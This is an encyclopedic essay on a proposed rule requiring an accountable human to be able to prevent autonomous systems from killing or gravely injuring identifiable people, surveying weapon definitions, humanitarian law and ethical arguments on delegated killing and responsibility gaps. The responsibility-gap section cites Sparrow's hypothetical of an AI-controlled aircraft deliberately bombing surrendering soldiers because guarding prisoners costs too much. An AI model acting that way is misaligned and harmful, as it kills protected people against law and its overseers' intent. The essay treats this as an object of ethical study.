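# Limits on AI systems causing death or severe physical harm without accountable human judgment

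## The proposed rule and the background to it

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, identifies, selects and engages targets without further human intervention. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes respect for the law of armed conflict, counts some old weapons as autonomous, including landmines and the automatic guns that warships fire at incoming missiles. Apart from landmines, armed forces have mostly limited such weapons to targets like missiles, radars and warships, in places without civilians and with an operator watching, according to the ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026). Those limits are loosening as militaries invest in munitions that search for targets and in AI to help find them. In August 2026 the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, and the ICRC's president, Mirjana Spoljaric,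 warned that the world was close to "the autonomous targeting of humans by machines", as Al-Monitor reported in *World must rein in autonomous weapons* (2026).

A proposed rule would require that an accountable human be able to prevent any action by an autonomous system, military or civil, that is likely to kill or gravely injure identifiable people. The rule is not existing law. States have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), but no treaty regulated them as of 6 November 2026, when the German Bundestag's research service finished its survey, *Menschliche Kontrolle beim Einsatz letaler autonomer Waffensysteme* (2026).

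### The four elements of the rule

The rule applies only to an autonomous action. The United States' *Agenda item 5(b)* (2020), a statement to the CCW's Group of Governmental Experts (GGE), illustrates the boundary with a missile that can recognise tanks. If an operator picks out one tank and fires the missile at it, the US military calls the weapon semi-autonomous. If the operator sends the same missile to circle over an area and attack whatever tanks it finds, the US military calls it autonomous. The rule covers the second use but not the first, in which a person has already decided which tank, and so which crew, to attack. The GGE settled on a different test in September 2026. According to a United Nations transcript, its chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, told delegates that the test is what a system can do, regardless of what its designers built it for. The rule is closer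 to the American approach because it applies to an action rather than a device.

For the rule to apply, death or severe injury must also be likely. A munition that dives on a crewed armoured vehicle will probably kill someone. A ship's gun that destroys a missile over empty sea probably will not, so the rule excludes it, although it is clearly an autonomous weapon. The diplomats' category is wider. In the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a draft from December of that year, a weapon still counts as a lethal autonomous weapon when its user intends only to destroy objects. The rule sets no numerical threshold for "likely", and whether it covers a weapon can change within minutes. If an airliner strays into the gun's field of fire, the rule covers the same gun on the same setting.

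"Identifiable people" is the most ambiguous of the four phrases. The more useful reading is that an observer could point to the people in harm's way at the moment of the action, without needing to know their names. This includes the crew of the vehicle under the diving munition, but not the people who will die over the next decade because a traffic-light program lengthens ambulance journeys by a few seconds. Those deaths may be just as certain, but they show up only in statistics. A stricter reading, limited to people the operator has picked out beforehand, would exclude nearly every autonomous weapon from the rule, because users of these weapons "likely will not know who or what will be struck", as the ICRC put it in June 2026 in *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons*.

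Finally, there must be an accountable human able to prevent the harm. That person needs authority, information, time and a working means of stopping the machine, and must be answerable to others for the result. An officer who watches the ship's gun and can halt it in time qualifies. A technician who sees the same information but has no authority to touch the controls does not, and neither does a commander who would face a court martial afterwards but has lost radio contact with the weapon.

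The rule's reach depends on when a person must be able to prevent the harm. If being able to decline to launch a weapon is enough, the rule forbids almost nothing, because anyone who launches one could have declined. If the person must be able to stop the particular strike, the rule forbids every autonomous weapon that might kill someone while out of radio contact. Much of the long argument over "meaningful human control", the demand that human involvement in the use of force be real and not nominal, is about positions between these two readings.

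### From activation to strike

People do much of the work before an autonomous weapon is launched. They decide which category of thing to attack and build a target profile, the sensor pattern that will trigger the weapon, such as a vehicle's shape or heat. They also set how close a match must be before the weapon acts, and where and for how long it may operate, and then someone activates it.

After that the weapon identifies, selects and engages a target. Its sensors measure heat, light, movement, shape, sound or radio signals, and its software compares the readings with the profile. If the match is good enough, the weapon selects that object as its target and applies force. The Israeli Harpy, in service since the 1990s, does this with radars. *Target Selection by Machines* (Lieber Institute, 2026), by the law professor Aurel Sari, describes how its users can launch it into an area without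 knowing where any radar is. The Harpy orbits, listens for radar emissions, compares each signal with a library of hostile air-defence systems and dives on a match. If the radar stops transmitting, it breaks off the attack. Its users decide in advance that active enemy radars are lawful targets, but they do not choose the particular radar it hits.

A person operates a remotely piloted drone, watching the video, choosing the target and firing, so the weapon is not autonomous even if the pilot is on another continent. Having an autopilot does not make it autonomous either. Some drones sold as piloted weapons can follow a target by themselves through the last seconds of a dive after the radio link has failed, but they still count as human-controlled as long as a person picked the target.

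The ICRC treats landmines as unsophisticated autonomous weapons because a mine's target profile is weight: a footstep or a vehicle sets it off after the person who laid it has left. In arguing for new rules, the ICRC draws on the record of anti-personnel mines, which most states have banned. Unlike a loitering munition, which searches for targets, a mine stays in one spot, where people can fence it off or clear it.

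Software that recommends targets may sift drone footage and phone records and put a building at the top of a list, but a person still has to order the strike, and a different weapon carries it out. The ICRC excludes these "decision support systems" from its definition for that reason. The rule excludes them too, provided that the person really decides. If an officer approves every entry on the list within seconds, the program has in effect chosen the targets, and it would be odd for a rule about preventing deaths to exempt it because a person pressed the button.

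### Supervision in and on the loop

Engineers and officers describe human supervision by its place in a "loop" of decisions. With a human in the loop, a person must approve each action. With a human on the loop, the system acts unless a person stops it. Both arrangements can have the same operator at the same screen, but if the operator does nothing, an in-the-loop weapon holds its fire while an on-the-loop weapon attacks. A jammed radio link therefore prevents an in-the-loop weapon from firing but leaves an on-the-loop weapon free to strike, unless its makers programmed it to break off.

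The US military defines its own terms in the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2023), a directive that the White House told the Pentagon in 2026 to review. A semi-autonomous weapon may engage only individual targets or "specific target groups" that an operator has selected. An operator-supervised autonomous weapon selects its own targets, but its operators can end an engagement before the damage becomes unacceptable. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* matches these roughly to in-the-loop and on-the-loop supervision, and gives examples of how loosely the labels fit. The American company Anduril has marketed its Altius drone as having an operator on the loop, but the company's chief executive said in 2023 that the operator makes the final decision on each attack, which puts a person in the loop. Russia's V2U, which Ukrainian intelligence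 says can find and attack targets where jamming has cut the radio, has nobody in or on the loop.

An operator's approval can also become outdated before a weapon reaches its target. Just Security gives the hypothetical example of a brigade that sends a drone swarm against a particular formation of tanks seen 20 minutes earlier. Under the directive, a particular formation counts as a specific target group, but a model of tank does not. By the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered to find cover, and the formation the operator approved as a target no longer exists. If the swarm then hunts for single tanks that may or may not have belonged to the formation, it is hard to say whether it is still carrying out a human choice.

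### What the law of war already asks

In armed conflict the rule would sit on top of international humanitarian law (IHL), which binds states and people, not machines. IHL allows soldiers to kill enemy soldiers. It also places three duties on whoever plans or carries out an attack:

- Distinction means attacking only combatants and military objectives. Civilians are off limits unless, and only for as long as, they take a direct part in the fighting. So is anyone hors de combat, that is, out of the fight through surrender, wounds, sickness or capture.
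- Proportionality means not launching an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the concrete military advantage. The duty concerns what the attacker could foresee, not how things turned out.
- Precautions are the practical care that makes the other duties possible: doing everything feasible to verify the target, choosing weapons and timing that spare civilians, and calling off an attack that turns out to be unlawful.

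Lawyers disagree about when the user of an autonomous weapon must judge whether its strikes will be lawful. The ICRC holds that the attack begins when the weapon is activated, because that is the last moment at which a human assesses anything. On this view, the user must be satisfied at activation that every strike the weapon might make will be lawful, whatever triggers it, across the whole area and period of operation. Nobody could be sure of that for a large town over a week, so the ICRC wants tight limits on targets, area and duration.

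Sari thinks this asks for something impossible. The duty to verify concerns the particular object under attack. A commander may know that mobile rocket launchers are lawful targets, but someone or something must still check whether the object the sensor has just found is a launcher or a civilian van. That check has to happen after activation, and a weapon that selects its own targets does it itself. Sari argues that if humans had to make every legal determination beforehand, no autonomous weapon could be lawful, and the ICRC itself does not go that far. He sees three options. The weapon can hand the decision back to a person, which takes time. It can make the legal judgement itself, which for proportionality is beyond current systems. Or it can break off whenever an attack would raise a question it cannot handle, which means missing many targets.

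Sari's objection is strongest where objects that resemble the target may enter the area. If a commander has good reason to believe that only enemy air-defence radars emit a certain signal, the machine has little left to check, and a careful officer could meet the ICRC's standard.

### Two cases

Case A is a loitering munition, a small drone with a warhead that circles until it finds a target and then crashes into it. A commander sends it over a 2 km by 2 km area of contested farmland for 30 minutes. It needs no approval to strike. An operator can call it off as long as the radio link holds, so a human is on the loop, at least at the start.

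In the first version, the target profile describes armoured vehicles, which lawyers call military objectives by nature. A tank is a lawful target at minute 1 and almost always still is at minute 29, but a civilian bus that carries soldiers for a morning becomes a civilian object again when they get off. The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) would therefore limit autonomous weapons to military objectives by nature. The half hour still matters, because a family may drive up beside the tank at minute 20, or the crew may climb out with their hands raised.

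In the second version, the profile describes people, for example a human outline carrying something the length of a rifle. The munition and the field are the same, but a person's legal status can change in seconds. The ICRC points out that a soldier putting down his weapon to surrender may look much like one raising it to fire to a sensor. In its working paper, it proposes banning any such weapon "triggered by the presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons". That ban would cover the second version of case A but not the first. The proposed rule treats both versions alike, because the armoured vehicle in the first has a crew who will probably die with it.

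Case B is a machine that protects its user but can also kill, such as an automated car or an insulin pump. The pump reads the blood sugar of a person with diabetes and adjusts the dose without anyone's approval. Too much or too little insulin can be fatal. There is no target or enemy, IHL does not apply, and a death means the machine has failed. Requiring a person to approve every dose would mean waking the user all night, which would remove much of the protection.

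The word "likely" is also hard to apply to the pump. Suppose that it sets a dose every five minutes, or 288 times a day, and that one dose in a billion kills. Each dose falls far below the rule's threshold, but 100,000 users would receive about 10.5 billion doses a year, and about ten of them would die. The manufacturer could foresee how many users would die but not who they would be. The problem with the car is lack of time. If it swerves to avoid a lorry and heads for a cyclist, the cyclist is identifiable and injury is likely, but the driver may have half a second to react and might be killed if the car waited for permission.

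The four views of the rule lead to different judgements of these cases, as case A shows. People who hold that no machine should decide to kill a person would forbid the version that targets people, however accurate the munition, and would have to explain why the crew of the armoured vehicle should be treated differently. Those who insist that someone must be able to answer for each death would ask who answers for a strike at minute 22, and whether that person could have foreseen or stopped it. People who think results and existing law are enough would compare the munition with the artillery or tired drone pilot that the commander would otherwise use. They would allow either version if it met the three duties and harmed no more protected people than those alternatives. A safety engineer would ask how often per hour of flight the munition strikes something it should not, set a limit on that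 rate before launch, and rely on the operator's abort button only as far as tests had shown it to work.

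## The view that no machine should decide to kill a person

Most objections to autonomous weapons concern their mistakes, which better engineering could in principle prevent. Some philosophers and lawyers object even to a weapon that makes none. Christof Heyns, a South African lawyer who was then the UN's special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, raised the issue in a 2013 report to the Human Rights Council. He asked whether it might be wrong to let a machine decide whom to kill and when, even if autonomous weapons could follow the law of war and saved lives on average. If it is wrong, he wrote, no level of technical competence can justify using them. His question covers enemy soldiers as well as civilians. Anyone who objects on the soldiers' behalf has to show that killing someone lawfully can still wrong them.

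The main difficulty for this view is that many people in war are already killed without anyone considering them individually. A shell kills whoever is in the trench, and a mine kills whoever steps on it. A frightened soldier may fire at a movement in the dark without thinking about who is there. Opponents of delegated killing have to explain what a machine does to its victim that the shell, the mine and the soldier do not.

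### Due process and the authority to kill

In *On banning autonomous weapon systems* (2012), Peter Asaro, a philosopher of technology and co-founder of the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, derives a duty not to delegate killing to machines from the human rights to life and due process. A state or a soldier may override someone's right to life only under limited conditions, and somebody has to establish that those conditions hold. Asaro denies that this is a sorting task, and gives the example of the ICRC's guidance on when a civilian is taking a direct part in the fighting. The civilian's act must be likely to do enough harm, cause that harm directly, and be meant to help one side against the other. Applying these tests means working out what a person intends and what would follow from the act, and careful people may disagree about both.

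For Asaro, due process is the right to have people make such judgements, including whether the rule fits the case at all, in a way that others can question. He thinks justice partly consists of human beings reasoning about other human beings, so leaving that reasoning to a machine would not be justice, however good the results. Finally, he argues that nobody can pass the authority to use force to a machine, because a machine is not responsible for anything. An officer may pass it to a subordinate because the subordinate is also a responsible person and the officer must keep supervising him. Asaro concludes that a human must make an informed decision about the lives at stake "in each and every use of force".

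Even if software could tell civilians from combatants better than any soldier, Asaro would have it advise the soldier, not make the decision. He would also reject nominal human control, because he thinks a badly trained person who approves targets from a list, with no time to think, is no better than an automaton.

Some of Asaro's supporting claims are out of date. He wrote that no known algorithm could weigh contradictory readings of a rule, which language models now do routinely, if not always well. His argument about authority does not depend on that claim. The proposal to use the software as an adviser has a drawback, though. If the software is the better judge, a soldier who overrules it will usually be wrong, and some people will die because a human made the final decision.

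Artillery is a harder problem for Asaro. Nobody gives the soldiers in a trench a hearing, and a gunner may lawfully shell it without knowing how many people are inside. If due process requires someone to consider each victim, much of modern warfare violates it. A defender of Asaro can propose a weaker requirement that shelling the trench would meet. An officer looked at that trench on that day and decided to attack the people in it, and a court can ask the officer why. In case A, the commander decided only that the munition should attack anything in four square kilometres that matched a profile. The difference is real, but it is one of degree. An officer who has a crossroads shelled at intervals through the night, to hit whoever is passing, knows no more about the victims than the commander in case A does, so if the argument rules out the munition, it should also rule out the shelling.

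Asaro accepts the comparison with mines and counts them among the precursors of autonomous weapons. Heyns went further and wrote that states banned landmines partly because machines should not have power over life and death. The history gives limited support to that claim. The ICRC attributes the ban to the mines' indiscriminate effects, and the ban covers only anti-personnel mines, even though anti-vehicle mines also kill people without anyone deciding to kill those particular people.

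### Dignity and mercy

Heyns's report is a standard source for the claim that machine killing violates human dignity, although its passages on the subject are about humanity and the value of life. Heyns notes that people let machines judge whether a ball was out but not try court cases, and that legal systems are reluctant even to try someone who is absent. He infers that grave decisions about a person call for human contact. He argues that a human being must make any decision to kill and take responsibility for each life lost, which machines cannot do because they "lack morality and mortality".

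He cites the two world wars as evidence of what that burden does to people. Leaders who had made the central military decisions later founded the United Nations, and when he wrote, nearly 70 years had passed without another global war. This is weak evidence, since nuclear weapons arrived at the same time.

His point about mercy is better. A machine built to meet the legal minimum may never break the law, but it will not show more restraint than the law requires, whereas a soldier who may lawfully shoot sometimes chooses not to. Robert Graves, a British officer in the First World War, described making this choice in his memoir *Goodbye to All That*. He had a German soldier in his telescopic sight, saw that the man was taking a bath, and disliked the idea of shooting someone naked. He handed the rifle to his sergeant, who shot the man.

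Later writers made the appeal to dignity explicit. Sharkey's *Autonomous weapons systems, killer robots and human dignity* (2018) cites Asaro, Heyns and Human Rights Watch's *Shaking the Foundations*. The usual objection is that a weapon that finds people by their profile treats them as sets of sensor readings. An ICRC expert quoted in JURIST's *Autonomous weapons prompt renewed push for binding global rules* (2026) spoke of reducing human life to "data, algorithm, sensor and machine operations". Heyns mentions a cruder comparison to exterminating vermin and imagines the weapons as a mechanised pesticide.

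The German philosopher Dieter Birnbacher, one of the critics Sharkey discusses, doubts that people under attack have any reason to care whether the attacker is a crewed bomber or a robot. Sharkey concludes that autonomous weapons can offend dignity in several ways but that other weapons do too, and she advises opponents not to rest their case on dignity alone. That seems right, because a heat-seeking missile also responds to a sensor reading, and people do not usually think that firing one at a crewed aircraft insults the pilot.

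Heyns has a better reply when autonomous weapons are compared with a frightened soldier. Fear may have driven out any thought of the victim, but the soldier who fired could have held back, and armies train soldiers on the assumption that they can. When an autonomous weapon strikes, there may be nobody who could hold back at that moment. Heyns concedes that soldiers' freedom to choose also lets them kill out of hatred, and he notes that robots would not act out of revenge or panic and do not rape. Whether an enemy soldier is better off facing humans therefore depends on how often humans hold back when they are permitted to kill and how often they kill people they should spare, and Heyns gives no figures for either.

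### Respect between enemies and acting for the right reasons

The Australian philosopher Robert Sparrow concedes in *Robots and Respect* (2016) that the case for autonomous targeting in some restricted settings is stronger than critics usually admit. He thinks the philosophical grounds for calling autonomous weapons evil in themselves are weaker than some critics have claimed, but still strong enough to support a ban.

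Sparrow's argument builds on the American philosopher Thomas Nagel, who held that even someone committing a hostile act must treat its target as a person to whom they could justify it. A soldier who shoots an enemy combatant could in principle say to him, "You were fighting us." For Nagel, this minimal relationship is part of what separates fighting from massacre. Sparrow argues that it is missing when an autonomous weapon picks its target, because nobody has decided that this person should be attacked.

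One reply is that the weapon is only a tool, like a long-range missile, and that the relationship holds between the victim and whoever launched it. Sparrow's answer relies partly on convention. Mutilating a dead enemy does him no further harm, yet soldiers regard it as a serious wrong because of the contempt it expresses. Similarly, sending machines to kill expresses contempt if people generally see it as treating the enemy like vermin. Shelling seems different partly because people have long regarded it as an ordinary way of fighting. But attitudes can change, as they did toward crossbows and submarines, which many people once thought dishonourable. If the public came to regard autonomous weapons as the careful option, this part of the objection to them would disappear.

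In *Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons* (2015), Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser argue that machines cannot have moral judgement because nobody can write it down as a list of rules. Even if they are wrong, and a machine always made the choice a good soldier would have made, they think something would still be missing, because the machine would not make that choice for the right reasons.

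To show that reasons matter, the philosophers imagine a racist who joins a just war for the chance to kill members of a group he hates. He obeys every rule and kills only enemy combatants. Most people would still see something wrong in what he does, and the philosophers explain this by saying that he kills for the wrong reasons. A machine cannot kill for the right reasons, so its killing is morally deficient in at least that way, even if it chooses its target faultlessly.

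A shell has no reasons either, but the gunner who fires it does, and the gunner has already chosen the target. The commander in case A has reasons for launching the munition, but those reasons do not determine which of several people in the field it will hit. The objection therefore applies to a weapon only to the extent that its target is still undecided after launch.

The objection is also weaker than the example suggests. The racist's hatred is what troubles people, and a machine has none. Lacking a good motive seems much less serious than having a wicked one. A farmer living in that field could sensibly prefer a machine with no motives that never hits civilians to a conscientious soldier who sometimes does. The objection may also rule out too much, because the automated car in case B has no reasons when it swerves towards a cyclist, and few people would ban it for that.

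### Why the ICRC would ban some autonomous weapons and restrict others

These arguments give some support to keeping a person involved in each killing, but they do not by themselves show where the law should draw a line. In a joint appeal on 25 August 2026, renewing a call they had made three years earlier, Guterres and Spoljaric proposed drawing it at the autonomous targeting of humans, which they described as "a moral red line". They asked states to start negotiating a treaty, and pointed to the CCW's review conference that November as the clearest opportunity. The appeal does not explain why the line is a moral one. It focuses on consequences: more danger to civilians, greater difficulty in establishing who is responsible for errors, and weapons that make it easier to wage war. According to a Reuters report on the appeal, carried by the Irish Times, there was no known use of fully autonomous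 weapons against human targets so far, which is true only if mines are not counted as such weapons.

Religious opponents put more weight on the principle. Owuamanam (2026), in *The machines must not choose who dies*, takes Pope Leo XIV's call to "disarm" artificial intelligence literally. Owuamanam, who is training as a Jesuit and works in humanitarian aid, also argues that automated force is unfair because it will fall hardest on the people least able to build it or resist it.

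The ICRC wants states to ban autonomous weapons whose effects their users cannot adequately predict, and anti-personnel autonomous weapons, which are designed or used so that people, rather than objects such as tanks, trigger them. One of its officials stressed to Al-Monitor that it does not want to ban every autonomous weapon. States would restrict the rest by limiting their targets, area of use, duration and number of attacks.

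Much of the ICRC's reasoning about people is legal. Its position paper largely leaves ethics aside and argues that a person's status can change between a weapon's activation and its strike. The ICRC also cites the rule against denying quarter, which forbids fighting on the basis that there shall be no survivors. A swarm that could not recognise wounded or surrendering soldiers might keep striking them until none survived.

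In its August 2026 working paper, the ICRC also worries that police forces could adopt such weapons, and that armed groups, criminals or terrorists could acquire or modify them. This is a good reason for treating people differently from objects, because a criminal gang would have little use for a munition that homes in on radars but could use one that finds people.

Precedent supports the same conclusion. States restricted mines in 1980 and again in 1996, when they required fencing and monitoring and limited how long some mines could stay active. In 1997, most states decided that these limits were not enough for anti-personnel mines and banned them, but left anti-vehicle mines lawful. The bans on blinding lasers and on exploding bullets for use against people also left armies free to develop similar weapons against equipment. The ICRC thinks such bans work best when adopted before a weapon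 is in use, as the laser ban was, because no army then has to give up a weapon it relies on.

The case for a ban is still partly ethical. Peter Maurer, a former president of the ICRC, based the proposed ban both on "ethical considerations to safeguard humanity" and on the legal protection of civilians and people hors de combat. *Targeting people* (2019), a briefing from the British disarmament group Article 36, argued for the same ban and linked it to growing concern about algorithmic bias.

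The GGE's draft of July 2026 did not include a ban on anti-personnel autonomous weapons. It also dropped an earlier provision limiting targets to military objectives by nature, which the ICRC wanted restored. The ICRC (2026) regretted that the November conference ended without a clear mandate to negotiate. *Machines should not make life and death decisions* (2026), published on the ICRC's blog on 3 December, calls on states to revisit a specific ban on weapons that target people.

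In case A, the ban covers only the munition that looks for people, however few mistakes it makes. The one that looks for armoured vehicles might still fail the restrictions, because the ICRC would allow it only where there are no civilians, and a family could drive across this farmland. The ICRC also wants a human to be able to supervise the munition and deactivate it in time, where feasible. If jamming, for example, made that impossible, the munition would need a reliable way to destroy or disable itself.

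The principle that no machine should decide to kill a person does not lead to this line. If the munition hits an armoured vehicle with three soldiers inside, no human has decided to kill those three, just as no human would have if it had hit them on foot. Heyns asks about using the weapons "against anyone, including enemy fighters", and Asaro wants a human involved in each decision to use lethal force. Both arguments apply just as strongly when the victim is in a vehicle. A line based on them would separate crewed from uncrewed targets, permitting the ship's gun that shoots down missiles and forbidding both versions of case A.

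A defender of the ICRC's line can answer that the commander is attacking the vehicle as a weapon, and that its crew are in danger because they operate it. Being inside a tank in battle is a clear sign of taking part, and a commander can plan for it in advance. That makes the machine's selection more reliable, but it doesn't return the decision to a person. Sparrow's appeal to what an act expresses supports the line a little better, since searching a field for human shapes looks more like hunting than searching it for tanks does. The line is easier to defend as a practical legal rule, because it bans the weapons most likely to kill unlawfully while armies still have little to give up.

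### Force by police robots

The comparison with a shell is much weaker in policing. Soldiers may attack enemy combatants because they are combatants, even when they pose no immediate threat, but under human rights law, as the ICRC summarises it, police may use force only when it is absolutely necessary and as a last resort. Someone has to judge what the person is doing now and whether talking, waiting or making an arrest would work. Police have no equivalent of the tank, and no target profile can describe a person they may kill on sight. Due process also has its ordinary meaning here, because a suspect has a right to a trial.

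Asaro therefore applies his duty to crowd control, border control and the guarding of prisoners as well as to war. Heyns thought the stricter tests of human rights law would be especially hard for machines to meet, and warned that governments could use such machines to suppress demonstrations. He also reports the argument that a robot, having no life to defend, can approach an unknown person and fire only if fired upon. That is an advantage, but having no life to defend also makes a killing harder to justify. A robot's operator, sitting somewhere safe, cannot claim to have shot because of personal danger, as police officers often do.

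The best-known killing with a police robot happened in Dallas in July 2016. Micah Johnson had shot dead five police officers at a protest and was holding out in a college building. After hours of failed negotiation, officers put about a pound of explosive on a bomb-disposal robot, steered it towards him by remote control and detonated the explosive, killing him.

San Francisco's Board of Supervisors voted on 29 November 2022 to let police use remotely controlled robots to kill in extreme cases. The police said they had no plans to arm the robots with guns but might use explosives. After a week of protest, the board reversed its decision and prohibited the use of robots to kill for the time being.

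Neither case involved an autonomous weapon. In Dallas, officers knew whom they were attacking and what he had done, and a person set off the charge, so the killing would satisfy the proposed rule. It is debatable whether the cornered man posed a threat that left no alternative, but the same question would arise if a marksman had shot him. The killing shows that police can quickly turn a machine bought for another purpose into a weapon, which gives some support to the ICRC's worry about policing. San Francisco's reversal is a problem for Sparrow's argument because the protesters objected to robots that a human would have controlled. Public revulsion at killer robots may therefore depend less on who makes the decision than his argument requires.

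## The view that someone must be able to answer for each death

It was always clear who had to answer for the killing in Dallas, because the police chief had approved the plan and defended it in public, and an officer had set off the charge. It would be less clear if a munition had found the gunman by itself. This worries even critics who don't think being killed by a machine is uniquely bad. They hold that somebody must be able to answer for every death in war, and they expect autonomous weapons to cause deaths for which it would be unfair to hold anyone responsible. Philosophers call this a responsibility gap.

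### How the gap arises

The term comes from Andreas Matthias's *The responsibility gap* (2004), which is mainly about civilian machines that learn. Matthias starts from the idea that people are responsible for something only if they know the relevant facts and can choose between different courses of action. An ordinary machine's operating manual describes what the machine will do, so the operator is responsible for the result as long as the machine behaves that way. If it doesn't, the manufacturer is responsible. For example, a man who burns down his house with a candle is responsible for the fire unless the candle exploded, in which case its maker is.

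A machine that learns while in use does not fit this scheme. Matthias imagines a lift system in an office tower that learns the building's traffic by trial and error. One day it leaves an executive waiting for half an hour on the 34th floor, and he misses an important meeting. Nobody programmed the lift to do that. The manufacturer could not have predicted it, because the lift has changed its own settings since leaving the factory, and it cannot learn without making some mistakes. The manufacturer may be able to prove that waiting times will fall overall, but that proof does not cover any particular wait. Matthias thought that society could not do without such machines and would have to find a way to deal with the gap.

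Robert Sparrow applied the problem to war in *Killer Robots* (2007), which imagines an aircraft controlled by an advanced AI that bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons. The AI has not malfunctioned. It detects the surrender and attacks deliberately, perhaps because it calculates that guarding prisoners would take too many resources. A human pilot who did this would face trial for a war crime, and Sparrow asks whom a court should try when an AI does it.

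Combined, the two arguments run as follows:

1. An army may use a type of weapon only if it is normally possible to hold someone responsible for the deaths it causes.
2. It is fair to hold a person responsible for a death only if that person had enough control over it.
3. The people who design and program a highly autonomous weapon do not have enough control over whom it kills.
4. The commander who sends it out does not have enough control either.
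5. Nobody can hold the weapon itself responsible.
6. There is no other plausible candidate.
7. Therefore armies may not use highly autonomous weapons.

Sparrow defends premise 1 partly by appealing to respect. He argues that killing people without anyone accepting responsibility treats them like vermin, and that their relatives are entitled to know who is responsible and why they died. He also argues that the rules of war would achieve little if prosecutors could never find anyone to charge. He allows for accidents, which happen in every war, but objects to weapons that by their nature usually leave nobody to hold responsible, and he counts anti-personnel mines among them.

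Sparrow thinks the weapon's designers are not to blame, for two reasons. They may have warned the army that the weapon sometimes attacks the wrong target, in which case the army accepted the risk. And if the weapon learns from experience, its choices may eventually depend little on the original program. He compares the designers to parents, who are not usually blamed for what their children do after leaving home.

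The commander is the obvious person to hold responsible, and the one armies prefer. A gunner answers for a shell that lands off target because he accepted that risk when he fired, and a commander who deploys an autonomous weapon could answer for the deaths it causes on the same grounds. Sparrow thinks this reasoning holds for a weapon that is merely unpredictable, but not for one that really chooses its own targets. The commander's orders influence that choice without settling it, so in Sparrow's view punishing the commander would mean punishing someone for a decision the weapon made.

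The remaining candidate for blame is the machine itself. Sparrow argues that punishment must make the guilty party suffer, in a way that would trouble people if the party turned out to be innocent. Cutting a robot's battery time would not trouble anyone in that way. If a machine could suffer like that, it would count as a person, and there would be no moral gain in sending it to war in place of a human soldier. Sparrow expects autonomous weapons to remain like child soldiers, who are too independent for their commanders to fully control but too immature to bear the blame themselves.

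The argument covers fewer weapons than its title suggests. Sparrow says that the autonomous weapons of his day were still like long-range artillery, so their commanders remained responsible. The loitering munition in case A belongs with them because it compares sensor readings with a profile and does not weigh the burden of taking prisoners. Matthias's version depends heavily on machines that keep learning after release, and an army can avoid much of that problem by freezing the software and testing the version it will use. Testing shows roughly how common a neural network's errors are, although it does not make them easy to explain.

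### Gaps in blame, explanation and duty

So far "responsible" has mostly meant "to blame". Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, argue that this is too narrow and that AI threatens four different things:

- Culpability is blame for wrongdoing, based on what a person intended, knew or controlled. There is a gap if a munition kills a farmer and everyone involved has a good excuse.
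- Moral accountability is the ordinary duty to explain one's actions to other people. There is a gap if the commander wants to tell the farmer's family why the munition chose him but cannot find out.
- Public accountability is the duty of officials to explain themselves to a body that can question and judge them, such as a parliament. There is a gap if the answers lie in a private company's software that the company will not disclose.
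- Active responsibility is the duty to prevent harm in the first place. There is a gap if engineers do not think that civilian safety is their job, or if soldiers know their duty but lack the training or the strength to resist pressure to misuse the weapon.

Active responsibility is forward-looking, while the other three kinds concern what happens after something has gone wrong. Sparrow's question about whom to try also arises then.

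Santoni de Sio and Mecacci also deny that learning machines created the problem. Large bureaucracies and companies have long caused harm through many small contributions, none of which seems bad enough to blame anyone for. An autonomous weapon adds more contributors and makes their work harder to trace. Freezing the software would not close every gap, partly because a weapon with fixed code can still pass through so many firms, testers and headquarters that nobody feels answerable for it. *What responsibility gaps are and what they should be* (2025) calls the whole concept of a responsibility gap defective and proposes splitting it into "epistemic responsibility gaps" and "control misalignments".

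### Replies to the argument

Simpson and Müller (2015), in *Just War and Robots' Killings*, dispute the argument at two points. The first is premise 4, that the commander lacks enough control, which they answer with Sparrow's own comparison to child soldiers. Joseph Kony's Lord's Resistance Army abducted children in Uganda and neighbouring countries and made them fight. Simpson and Müller see no gap in responsibility in that case, because Kony and his lieutenants are responsible for what the children did. They argue that anyone who gives a dangerous task to someone unfit to do it is negligent and is responsible for the result. The same would be true of a general who sends out a weapon with a partly formed will of its own.

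This works for Sparrow's example of the surrendering soldiers, because a weapon that might decide to murder prisoners is unfit for use, and whoever deployed it should have known that. It does not cover a commander who chose a well-tested weapon, followed the instructions and was unlucky. Simpson and Müller accept that nobody may be to blame in that case, but they deny that this makes the weapon impermissible, so they in effect reject premise 1.

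Their model is a bridge, which engineers build to a "tolerance level", the degree of reliability that law or morality requires. The driver is to blame if the bridge collapses because a seven-tonne lorry crossed it despite a five-tonne limit, and the builder is to blame if it collapses because the concrete contained too much sand. But if it falls in a flood of a kind expected once in 300 years, it may be nobody's fault, because making it strong enough would have wasted money that could do more good elsewhere. People do not conclude from such a collapse that bridges are immoral.

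A weapon differs from a bridge because the people it endangers don't use it and haven't agreed to the risk. Simpson and Müller answer this point with an example in which 20 million people each face a 1 in 500,000 risk of death, so about 40 are expected to die. One policy cuts the risk to 1 in 19 million for 19 million people but raises it to 1 in 100,000 for the other million. Expected deaths fall to 11, but the million have a fair complaint because the policy puts them in greater danger to protect others. Another policy removes the risk for 10 million people and cuts it to 1 in 1 million for the other 10 million. Expected deaths fall to 10, and everyone is safer than before, though some benefit more than others.

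Simpson and Müller think a good autonomous weapon would resemble the second policy. It would remove the danger to the attacker's soldiers and reduce the danger to the enemy's civilians. They therefore require that the weapon put those civilians at less risk than an all-human force would, and that the risk be as low as technology allows. If it meets both conditions, the remaining wrongful deaths are tragic but blameless, although the victims' families may still be owed compensation.

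Santoni de Sio and Mecacci think this comes close to assuming what it should prove. Engineers know what reasonable care means for a bridge because they have centuries of experience with loads and materials, but lawyers are still arguing about whether anyone can set a comparable standard for AI. The criticism is stronger for a munition that must tell fighters from civilians in a town than for one that must recognise tanks in a desert, where testers can count the errors. So Simpson and Müller's second reply succeeds only for weapons whose error rates testers have measured in conditions like those of the battle, including an enemy's attempts to fool the sensors.

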